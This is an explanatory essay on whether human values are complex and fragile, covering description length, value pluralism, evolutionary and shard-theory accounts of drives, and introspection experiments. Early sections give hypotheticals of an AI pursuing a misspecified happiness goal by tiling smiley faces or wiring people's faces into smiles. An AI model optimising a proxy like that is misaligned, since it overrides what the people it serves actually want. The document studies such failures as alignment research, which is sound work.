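# Whether human values are complex and fragile, or only appear so

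## What it means to call values complex or fragile

People appear to care about many things, including pleasure, friendship, knowledge, fairness and freedom. Philosophers have disputed since antiquity whether these values are fundamentally distinct or all derive from one or two basic ones. Over the past two decades, writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the same dispute. Anyone who wants a powerful machine to act on human values has to know how much there is to convey, and how much harm a mistake in conveying it would do.

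A 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard shows the difficulty. He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then making that recognition the basic motive of more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded whenever people were happy. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would read expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that photographs of ordinary smiles and frowns fit many different concepts, some of which count a molecular smiley face as a smile, so the photographs don't determine which concept a machine will learn. He added that even a machine that learned exactly the human concept of a smile could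 reach its goal by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

Yudkowsky had made the general point a year earlier. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user can specify, by any route that physics allows. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building. If the wish rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". *Value is Fragile* (2009) added that losing a single part of that morality could leave the future worthless, and *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) presented the argument at an academic conference.

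Two theses came out of these writings. Complexity of value is the thesis that the shortest full description of human values is long. Fragility of value is the thesis that strongly pursuing a slightly wrong or incomplete version of human values loses most of what is valuable.

### Complexity as length of description

"Long" has a technical sense here. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it and then stops, written K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }, where U is a general-purpose programming language, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the standard examples. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of ten thousand fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to its length. The digits of π look as random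 as the coin tosses, but a short program can print any number of them.

Human values might, like π, look irregular and still follow from a short rule. Failing to find such a rule after a long search would not settle the question, because, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain, no program can compute K in general. One can find shorter and shorter descriptions of a thing but usually cannot tell whether the latest is close to the shortest. Failed attempts can therefore only make the complexity thesis more probable, while a convincing short description of human values would refute it.

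Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* (2016) that we should expect the attempts to fail because most strings do not compress. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes has a description of 990 bytes. (The true fraction is far smaller, since ten bytes is eighty bits.) The counting is sound, but it applies to strings picked at random, and nobody thinks human values arose that way. The two sides disagree about whether evolution, culture and reflection produced values that a simple rule can describe.

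How complex people expect value to be may depend on their view of what morality is. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in a comment on Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. If value depends on the makeup of human beings, it can be complex because they are, and Occam's razor is no objection. People who think moral facts hold regardless of anyone's makeup tend to expect something simpler. Ord thought LessWrong's writers were far too sure that value depends on human makeup, given a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% towards its denial. Other commenters replied that the gap was much narrower among specialists in the foundations of ethics, at 42.5% to 38.2%.

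K also depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every x, because a translator of fixed length lets any program in one language run in the other. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can matter a great deal for one particular object, so Grünwald and Vitányi attach little meaning to an exact figure for a single object. Someone could invent a language with a built-in command for "do what humans value" and so describe human values in one word, but the translator for that language would have to contain everything the word left out. The complexity thesis therefore needs to be stated in terms of an ordinary language, as Yudkowsky does when he claims that what people care about would not fit on a page of Python.

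The length of a description also depends on what its reader already has. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as extra input. The full text of a novel is long, but "third from the left" is enough to identify it for someone standing at the right bookshelf. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) explains that the choice of language still matters only up to a constant. Let x be human values and y be access to human beings. Then K(x) may be very large while K(x|y) is small, since a short instruction such as "find out what these people would approve of after careful thought" might specify the values.

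Yudkowsky builds this distinction into the thesis. The thesis concerns an AI that must do right "without further looking at humans", and it denies only that a programmer could solve the problem simply by writing down the goal directly. It is compatible with a short instruction to learn the goal from people. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to prevent a related misreading. He explained that the essay is about how much a machine must contain in order to want the right things, and that a superintelligence could of course predict or understand human values.

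Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Yudkowsky allows that a tiny program might in principle locate human values by replaying evolution billions of times until something like humanity appeared, so K(x) could be small in the strict sense. He excludes such programs because they would need absurd amounts of computing power and would create and discard whole races of thinking beings. The thesis people argue about is therefore a little narrower than its mathematical label suggests, since it concerns only descriptions that someone could write down and use.

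### Fragility as a relation between error and loss

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines fragility by a procedure: modify an accurate description of human values, optimise the world for the modified version, and judge the result by the original. This can be made more exact with a utility function, which gives each state of the world a number, higher for better states. Let V be the utility function for the true values and V′ the one an agent pursues. Let x* be the best reachable state according to V, and x′ the best according to V′. The loss is V(x*) − V(x′), and values are fragile if a small difference between V and V′ makes the loss nearly as large as the total possible gain.

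Two things must be specified before this definition can be tested. One is how hard the agent pursues V′. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, includes "extreme optimization" in the definition, and Hibbard's machine shows why. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so its error does no harm, but the same error becomes catastrophic once it can rebuild faces.

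The fragility thesis also depends on how we measure the size of an error. Yudkowsky measures it in text. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%, if the missing bytes were the ones that required somebody conscious to enjoy it. Yet a small change in a text can greatly change what the text recommends, as when a "not" is dropped from a contract. If we instead call an error small when V and V′ never differ by more than ε on any state of the world, then the loss from optimising V′ instead of V cannot exceed 2ε, because V′ underrates the best state by at most ε and overrates the state it ranks highest by at most ε. *On the fragility of values* argues along different lines that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full as a utility function, and that the fragility lies in the initial definition.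 So the fragility thesis has force only if errors that look small to the people making them can badly misstate the value of some possible future.

Complexity is how long a correct description has to be, and fragility is how much is lost when the description is slightly wrong. Something can have either property without the other. A forty-digit lottery number has both, since nothing much shorter identifies it and one wrong digit loses the prize. A photograph is complex but not fragile, because it takes millions of bits to describe but is still recognisable with a few thousand wrong pixels. A four-character password is too short to be complex, but it is fragile because one wrong character locks the owner out. A preference for mild temperatures is neither, since it takes few words to describe and a thermostat two degrees off does little harm.

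The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* explains fragility by pointing out that dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% like your friend. But a phone number is short, so the comparison does not support complexity. A full description of human values in a few lines would refute the complexity thesis but not the fragility thesis, because an agent that pursued a slightly wrong version of those lines might still lose nearly everything. A long description does offer more places to go wrong, which is one reason the two theses usually appear together.

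### One value or many

People who argue that human values are complex usually cite a list that the moral philosopher William Frankena published in 1973. Its eighteen headings include life, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, beauty, virtue, love, the just distribution of goods, power, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), the list covers the answers of almost every philosopher who has asked what is good for its own sake. It has an obvious omission in nature, since some people value a wilderness or a species apart from any use or enjoyment it gives.

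A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person values for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a chain of questions. If asked why it is good to help someone in need, a person might say that it meets the need. If asked what is good about that, they might say that it brings pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing just is good, and at that point the chain has reached a terminal value.

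Monism is the view that every such chain ends in the same basic value, and pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one another. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick took pleasure to be the one basic value, which implies that friendship and knowledge matter only as means to it. Monism was the dominant view for most of the history of philosophy, though Blum (2023) counts only a few contemporary defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that almost everyone, including monists, accepts that people choose among many different good things in daily life. Monists and pluralists disagree about what makes those things good, so a long list of goods cannot settle the dispute.

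Yudkowsky proposes testing the claim that people want A only as a means to B by looking for a better way of getting B. A little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, so a weak agent that cared only about happiness might promote freedom. A powerful one would find something more efficient, such as a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Most people recoil from that outcome, which suggests that they wanted freedom for more than the happiness it brings. The test is good for exposing hasty reductions. It is weaker as proof of pluralism, because it relies on present reactions, which a convinced hedonist will dismiss as prejudice.

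Counting values is a poor way to measure their complexity. Frankena's whole list takes up a few hundred characters, so if values are complex in Kolmogorov's sense, most of the length must come from specifying what "love" or "achievement" refers to. Yudkowsky imagines an AI trying to learn what counts as worthwhile happiness. It proposes tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. After each refusal it needs a fact that the earlier answers did not imply, and it is soon asking what makes a human relationship a good one. A monist about happiness could therefore have more complex values than a pluralist with three precisely defined goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly observes that a theory on which only "well-being" matters may be monist in name alone, if the word covers pleasure,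 health, achievement and more.

### Complex values and simple futures

Wei Dai argued that complex values need not lead to a rich and varied future. His example is an alien who has all the values of a typical human being and one more, a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter that does nothing except feel intense pleasure. The alien cares about this far more than about anything else, but while it is out of reach he behaves much like everyone else. If he had a superintelligence that shared his values, the universe would become uniform, even though his values are no simpler than ours.

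Wei Dai suspected that humans might resemble the alien more than they think. Most human desires stop growing at some point. A person can have enough food, music and close friends, and the resources of a galaxy would add little to any of these. Perhaps only a few desires, such as a wish for as many happy lives as possible, would keep absorbing resources at that scale, and those few would determine what most of the universe looked like. An agent that pursued only those desires might then secure nearly all of what people want, even though its description of human values omitted most of them.

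The argument assumes that values are additive, as Wei Dai himself noted. If a billion happy lives are worth a billion units and friendship adds a hundred more, leaving friendship out barely lowers the total. If friendship instead multiplies the worth of each life, leaving it out can reduce the total to zero.

### How values could only appear complex

Frankena's list and the refusals of Yudkowsky's imagined user are evidence about apparent values, meaning the values a person seems to have, judging by their present behaviour, feelings and statements. If human values are simpler than these, three different accounts could explain the difference.

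The variety in people's choices may come from their circumstances. A person who lights a fire in January and opens the windows in July seems to want opposite things, but wants only to be comfortable. If much of human life works like this, a record of people's choices is long, but K(choices | circumstances), the length of the shortest description of those choices given the circumstances, is small. On this account, people's preferences are real, but there are fewer of them than an observer would guess.

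Alternatively, the variety may be real now but disappear on reflection. Endorsed values are the ones a person would keep after full reflection. Philosophers often picture reflection as ending in reflective equilibrium, where people have adjusted their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Someone who now cares about honesty, loyalty and fairness separately might come to see all three as forms of respect for other people, or might drop one. In 2011 Wei Dai asked what justifies assuming that the full list would survive.

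The remaining possibility is that some items on the list were never values. A drive motivates behaviour whether or not the person approves of it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving away has the drive without the value. The LessWrong Wiki makes a similar concession, that perhaps only some of our values matter morally and that those might form a manageable set. But its argument for many terminal values starts from drives. It says that natural selection gave people separate motives that persist whether or not they still serve reproduction, so there is no reason to expect the motives to reduce to one. Someone who disowns many of those motives could accept all of that history and still reject the conclusion about values.

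## Why evolution would produce many separate motives

The evolutionary history behind the LessWrong Wiki's argument comes mostly from Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection preserves genes by a single criterion, inclusive fitness. A gene spreads if it helps its carriers, or relatives who probably share it, leave more offspring. Yet hardly anyone thinks about inclusive fitness, and people want many other things. Yudkowsky's explanation has six steps.

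1. Selection favours whatever raises inclusive fitness and nothing else.
2. A creature could in principle want only that. It would eat because it knew that the starving leave no descendants, and sex with contraception would not interest it.
3. Such a creature would have to know which actions lead to more descendants, and no ancestral brain could work this out. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, the fat carries the animal through the winter, and the animal mates in spring and has young in summer.
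4. Selection could, however, favour brains that found sugar rewarding. An animal that likes sweet fruit only has to learn how to get more of it. Separate rewards arose in the same way for building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex.
5. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. Replacing all of these with one explicit goal would have meant redesigning the brain at a stroke, and selection works by small changes.
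6. A reward keeps its pull when its link to reproduction breaks, so people use contraception and eat sweets.

Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire".

People sometimes object to the second step by saying that an animal with no separate drive to eat would starve. Yudkowsky replies that an animal that wanted only to reproduce would eat once it knew that starving would prevent this, and would explore its surroundings once it knew that exploring would help. He therefore thinks such an animal was possible, and that humans have other motives only because selection cannot redesign a whole system at once. He allows that another billion years of selection on intelligent creatures might produce such an animal.

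Contraception is good evidence for the sixth step. Couples who use it know it prevents pregnancy, so a mistaken belief about where children come from cannot explain their behaviour. If they wanted sex only as a means to descendants, they would not want it when using contraception.

The argument rests on a principle from the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992), who argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a problem affecting reproduction. Selection shapes these mechanisms over many generations and cannot tailor behaviour to one person's situation. A person's behaviour is caused by the mechanisms together with their present surroundings. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, one should therefore ask what mechanism makes people like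 salt, and how it suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, when much of human evolution took place, rather than how the salt raises her fitness. In a companion essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky makes the same point about chocolate. Human taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but they now operate among cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

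One commenter on LessWrong objected that this is like calling a chess computer an instruction-executer instead of a maximiser, when executing instructions is how it maximises. The two descriptions do imply the same behaviour until circumstances change, but then a maximiser would adjust its behaviour and an executer would carry on as before.

Tooby and Cosmides go further than Yudkowsky. They think that a goal such as having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system, and that people's actual goals are more like "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They also argue that a general-purpose learner with no built-in content would face a combinatorial explosion, with more possible actions and consequences than it could ever examine. If they are right, any capable mind needs many specialised mechanisms, and the variety in human motives is less of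 a historical accident than Yudkowsky supposes. But many of these mechanisms, such as those for learning a language or keeping track of objects, are not motives. They serve whatever a person wants, so counting mechanisms overstates the number of motives.

Nor does the argument fix that number. A creature with only five drives would use contraception and overeat much as people do.

### Stand-ins for natural selection

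There is some reason to expect the number of separate motives to grow. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes up the psychologist Donald T. Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector, an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before it kills the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. The taste stands in for natural selection, which would eventually remove animals that ate such berries.

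A stand-in of this kind can mislead an animal, since some poisonous fruit is sweet. Where the same mistake recurs, animals with a further check against it do better than animals without one, so the checks accumulate. Later checks tend to be more abstract and to concern events further in the future. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can recognise a thorn bush and imagine the pain walks around it. In this hierarchy, many partly independent selectors assess different aspects of a situation, and Heylighen stresses that their assessments are never combined into one score. In humans, conscious reflection resolves conflicts between the selectors.

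On this account, the number of drives depends on how often earlier drives went wrong, which could be very often. This supports the claim that human values are complex better than contraception does. However, Heylighen defines values very broadly, as systematic preferences, and his selectors include hormones, the sense of balance and the immune system. In his view, even a cell membrane that lets in food and keeps out toxins has a primitive value system. Most people don't know or care what their immune cells attack, so much of the hierarchy falls outside what we would ordinarily call their values.

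Even without a central score, the outcome could also have a simple description. A flock of starlings has no leader, but computer models imitate its turns quite well with about three rules per bird.

Heylighen infers that most human values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them unknowingly, and that the values they can state are a small part of the total. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and forgot that he also wanted to eat and to hug his family. If most values are like these, lists such as Frankena's leave out much of what motivates people, and nobody could write out a machine's values by hand. But an unstated rule need not be long. English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", following a rule that they cannot state but that takes only one line to write.

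### How much is innate

It is much easier to see how genes could produce a taste for sugar than a concern for justice. The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks the difference is fundamental. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes cannot directly make anyone afraid of death, because that fear requires a concept of death, which children have to learn. Nobody could predict from a child's DNA which brain cells will store the concept, so a circuit that the genes laid down in advance would have to find those cells after the brain had learned it. An engineer who wanted an AI to value trees would face the same problem of first finding the concept of a tree inside a trained network.

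Turner extends the argument to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner and other people's status. Genes can, however, use direct sensory signals. The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable location, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward.

People who are blind from birth care about other people too, though their brains develop a very different layout. This is evidence against the idea that the concept of a person always forms in roughly the same place relative to the visual areas, where a circuit could look for it. Turner put the chance that evolution found some other way of detecting thoughts about people at under 4%. He raised his estimate to about 8% after a conversation with another researcher, then lowered it to 3%.

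Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, later developed shard theory. On this theory, genes supply fairly crude rewards, and most values grow out of those rewards through experience. For example, a child comes to care about the people who feed, warm and comfort them.

Imprinting looks like a counterexample, because a newly hatched chick learns to follow its own mother although its genes cannot contain a picture of her. One commenter proposed that an innate circuit detects any large thing moving nearby, which is nearly always a parent, and that this is enough guidance for the chick to learn the rest. When the first large moving thing is a human or a glider, the chick follows that instead. The commenter thought that attraction, jealousy and empathy start from similar cues, such as faces, smiles and tones of voice. Turner answered that the eye detects a large moving object directly,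 so imprinting does not show that genes can locate an abstract concept.

Another commenter pointed out that animals were regulating hunger and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it learned to predict the signals from these older systems. The thought of an armed stranger can therefore trigger the body's fear response, which then guides the person's plans. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that genes influence abstract concepts in this way. Both objections help explain how a fairly small set of built-in signals could steer people towards quite specific concerns.

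The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejected shard theory in 2022 as a version of the blank slate, the view that learning and culture supply most of the content of the mind. He argued that genes build spines and retinas through thousands of interacting steps, and that the variants that build better ones spread. He saw no reason why values should evolve differently, so genes would never need to locate anything in a finished brain.

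Miller's main evidence was heritability, the share of a trait's variance across a population that behaviour geneticists' models attribute to genetic differences. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49%. The figure for political values is about 40%, and researchers have also found some heritability in religiosity, moral attitudes and tastes in food.

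These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that culture alone fills the mind, but they do not show how many drives are innate. Heritability describes differences between people, so it does not detect a motive that everyone has to the same degree. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, argue that it is only a correlation and does not measure the contribution of nature against that of nurture. A heritable trait may also depend on learning. Turner gave the example of mathematical skill, which is heritable although our ancestors were under little pressure to be good at mathematics. Pope told Miller that he had expected genes to account for about half of the variation in values anyway. Genes that alter what a person finds rewarding will also alter what the person learns from those rewards.

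Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose picture of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, thinks the innate rewards are more intricate than Pope and Turner's word "crude" suggests. They also change as the body matures, as when the sex drive rises at puberty. But he agrees that most particular desires come from learning. A person may like a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and five thousand other things without having a gene for each. Genes probably affect taste and the sense of beauty, and experience shapes these into particular likings.

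This also explains why the heritability of behaviour tends to rise with age, a finding Miller had used against shard theory. A girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics attractive may never hear anyone argue for it as a child. By adulthood she probably has, and the arguments appeal to her.

Byrnes complains that Pope and Turner say "values" where he would say "desires". Their theory is indeed about apparent values, and it leaves open which of those values a person would endorse.

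### How long a description this implies

Byrnes guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Thousands of lines is far more than Yudkowsky's page of Python, but programmers often write programs of that length. Pope and Turner would expect the innate part to be shorter, with nearly all of the rest coming from experience. Miller would expect it to be longer. His heritability figures don't show that it is, because the number of genes that affect a trait is a poor guide to the trait's complexity. Height, for example, is a single number, but thousands of genetic variants affect it.

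The size of the genome gives a rough upper limit on K(D), the complexity of the innate drives D. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Therefore K(D) ≤ 6 × 10⁹ + c, where c is the length of whatever else one needs to get from the DNA to the drives.

This limit is probably far too high as an estimate, since the same DNA also has to build the rest of the body. On the other hand, c may be large, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it and development also depends on the environment. Miller credits Tooby and Cosmides with observing that the genome can leave out whatever the environment reliably provides. For example, genes don't need to encode how objects fall, because every child grows up among falling objects.

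More importantly, the genome's size limits only the complexity of the drives. Suppose a fixed learning process produces adult values V from innate drives D and a person's experience E. Then K(V) ≤ K(D) + K(E|D) + c′, where c′ is the length of a description of that process. A lifetime of experience contains far more than 750 megabytes, so the genome's size places no useful limit on the complexity of V. Pope argued in reply to Miller that a genome this size could not specify the contents of a brain, so people must learn most of them. A critic replied that a small program can produce far more data than it contains, such as the digits of π.

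If Pope and Turner are right, K(V|E) could be small even though K(V) is large. A programmer could describe the rewards and the learning process, and the program would learn the details of the values from experience. But the same program would learn different values from different experience, so the programmer would also have to give it the right experience.

### Deep Blue's eight thousand parts

Perhaps the drives themselves follow from a short rule, such as the criterion that produced them. A commenter under *Value is Fragile* argued this using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky had written that if the information needed to aim at a good outcome is lost, the good outcome is lost too. The commenter replied that Deep Blue judged chess positions with a function of about 8,000 parts, and that someone could throw them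 all away and still rebuild the machine knowing only that its purpose was to win. In the commenter's view, the parts were implementation details, and a programmer who insisted on preserving them would severely hamper any attempt to improve the machine. The commenter thought human values were the same kind of detail.

The claim about chess is correct. The rules of chess and the instruction to win fit on a few pages, and they determine the value of every position, because an unlimited search would show whether it is won, lost or drawn. Deep Blue needed its 8,000 parts because it could not search that far. As the commenter acknowledged, a rebuilt machine would have different parts, but it would still win, which is all its builders wanted.

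Another commenter asked what would follow if Deep Blue had emotions. If it took joy in satisfying each of the 8,000 parts, whether or not it won the game, it would care about the parts themselves, and losing them would be a disaster for it, whatever its programmers had intended. For example, one part might reward keeping the king safe behind a row of pawns. Late in the game, the king is often more useful in the middle of the board, so a machine built only to win would ignore this part, while one that enjoyed sheltering its king would keep doing so even if that meant losing.

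People are like the machine with emotions when it comes to reproduction. They knowingly satisfy their sex drive while preventing conception, even though the drive evolved because it led to reproduction. "Maximise inclusive fitness" is a short rule, but it does not describe what people want.

The rule would not be enough to reconstruct human drives either. One would also have to know that sugar was scarce in the ancestral environment, and countless other facts like it, and some drives may have been largely a matter of luck. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky guessed that an alien species that had also evolved would be very likely to feel pleasure and pain, fairly likely to feel a human kind of boredom, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. If he is right, someone who knew only that we evolved by natural selection could predict that we feel pain but not that we have a sense of humour, so a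 description of human drives would have to include humour separately.

But the reply about emotions assumes that the machine cares about each part for its own sake, which a monist denies of humans. The first commenter's choice of reproduction as the goal was easy to criticize, because few people regard it as the point of their lives. A monist could choose happiness instead, and say that friendship, knowledge and the rest are rough guides to it, just as a sheltered king is a rough guide to winning at chess. Contraception is no objection to this version, because couples may use it to be happier. To answer it, critics would need cases in which people knowingly give up happiness for something like friendship or knowledge, and would still do so after thinking it over.

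### From drives to endorsed values

The evolutionary argument makes it very likely that people have many drives that do not reduce to a wish for descendants, but it does not show that people would endorse them all. At the end of *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky welcomes the variety of human desires. He admits that his own tastes for novelty and complexity came from the same evolutionary process, and answers, "So what?" That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an evolved origin discredits a value, but it does not address people who have considered a drive and would rather not have it. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Wei Dai called the taste for salt and sugar an accident of history that he would give up with little hesitation. Another commenter wanted to be rid of the hatred of outsiders, and a third asked whether that would also mean losing a special love for family and friends.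 Knowing that a drive evolved cannot settle whether to keep it, because the same process produced both the drives people would keep and those they would discard.

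## What introspection reveals about our motives

Lists of human values such as Frankena's depend largely on what people say they care about, which they usually learn by introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states. If introspection is unreliable, people may have fewer, more, or different values than they report. Psychologists have mostly tested whether people can say what led them to a particular choice, which is a narrower question.

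### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when an interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

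In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of answers like "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

People also credited influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people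 explain their own reactions with the same common-sense theories an outsider would use. Such explanations are correct only when the theory happens to fit the case.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A more serious criticism is that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, note that people usually examined the stockings from left to right. If a shopper preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the one before, she would end up choosing the rightmost of several identical pairs. She would have been judging quality, just as she said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone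 who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, which nobody would explain as an unconscious influence of Thursday.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that the stockings study asks about the causes of a decision process, when introspection can only be expected to reveal the process itself. Sher and Winkielman (2014) argue that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences, though they agree that many studies measure awareness badly.

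Even if Nisbett and Wilson were right that shoppers overlooked the effect of position on their choice, the shoppers were still right that they wanted good stockings. To cast doubt on a list of values, an experiment would have to show that people are wrong about the reasons they give, not just that they leave out some causes.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), at Lund University in Sweden, came closer to showing this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They asked 120 people to look at pairs of photographs of women's faces and choose the more attractive face. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they identified in an interview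 afterwards. The rate was no higher when the two faces looked very different. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

Independent raters found that participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, so it could not have been the reason for their choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had actually chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them.

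The same thing happens with other choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers before asking them to taste or smell their choice again. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. Participants filled in a paper survey, and when they turned back to it, two of the statements had changed so that their answers now expressed the opposite view. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the position they had just rejected.

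These experiments show that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not how often they do so when nobody has tricked them. People explaining a real choice may have a true reason to report, unlike those explaining a choice they never made. Johansson and colleagues themselves call it a "radical reading" to suppose that invention is the norm, and they expect that most participants would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. People also seem to partly register the change. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study from Argentina, found that people were less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they did not notice the alteration.

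The moral survey is the hardest of these results to dismiss, but it may be better evidence about opinions than about values. Someone who cares about both privacy and public safety can argue sincerely for or against government surveillance. If people have several values that often conflict, we should expect them to be able to defend either side of many questions.

### Moral dumbfounding

In an unpublished study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In the best known, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students thought this was acceptable. The others often mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, and the interviewer reminded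 them that the story ruled these out. Many then gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) repeated the study and found that many people did not believe the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest was wrong whatever its effects. Once the researchers excluded both groups, almost nobody condemned the siblings without a reason. The philosopher Peter Railton added that a reckless act can be wrong even if it turns out well. If the siblings had played Russian roulette, few people would excuse them just because neither was hurt.

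People would also be unable to give a reason for a value if it were terminal. Most people soon run out of answers when asked repeatedly why pain is bad, but nobody concludes that they don't mind pain. A student who says that incest is just wrong may likewise be stating a terminal value. The interviews do undermine the reasons the students gave first. Taken at face value, those reasons would have suggested that the students cared only about preventing harm, making their values look simpler than they were.

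### How well people know what they weigh

Recent experiments have found much better introspection than Nisbett and Wilson did. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

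To check the reports, the researchers worked out the weights that best explained each person's choices. In the standard model, an option's value is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉, where a₁ is its score on the first attribute and w₁ is how much the person cares about that attribute. They also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute, and then compared the fitted weights with the reported ones.

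In the two studies of homes, the average correlation between how much weight people said they gave each attribute and the weight inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For films it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

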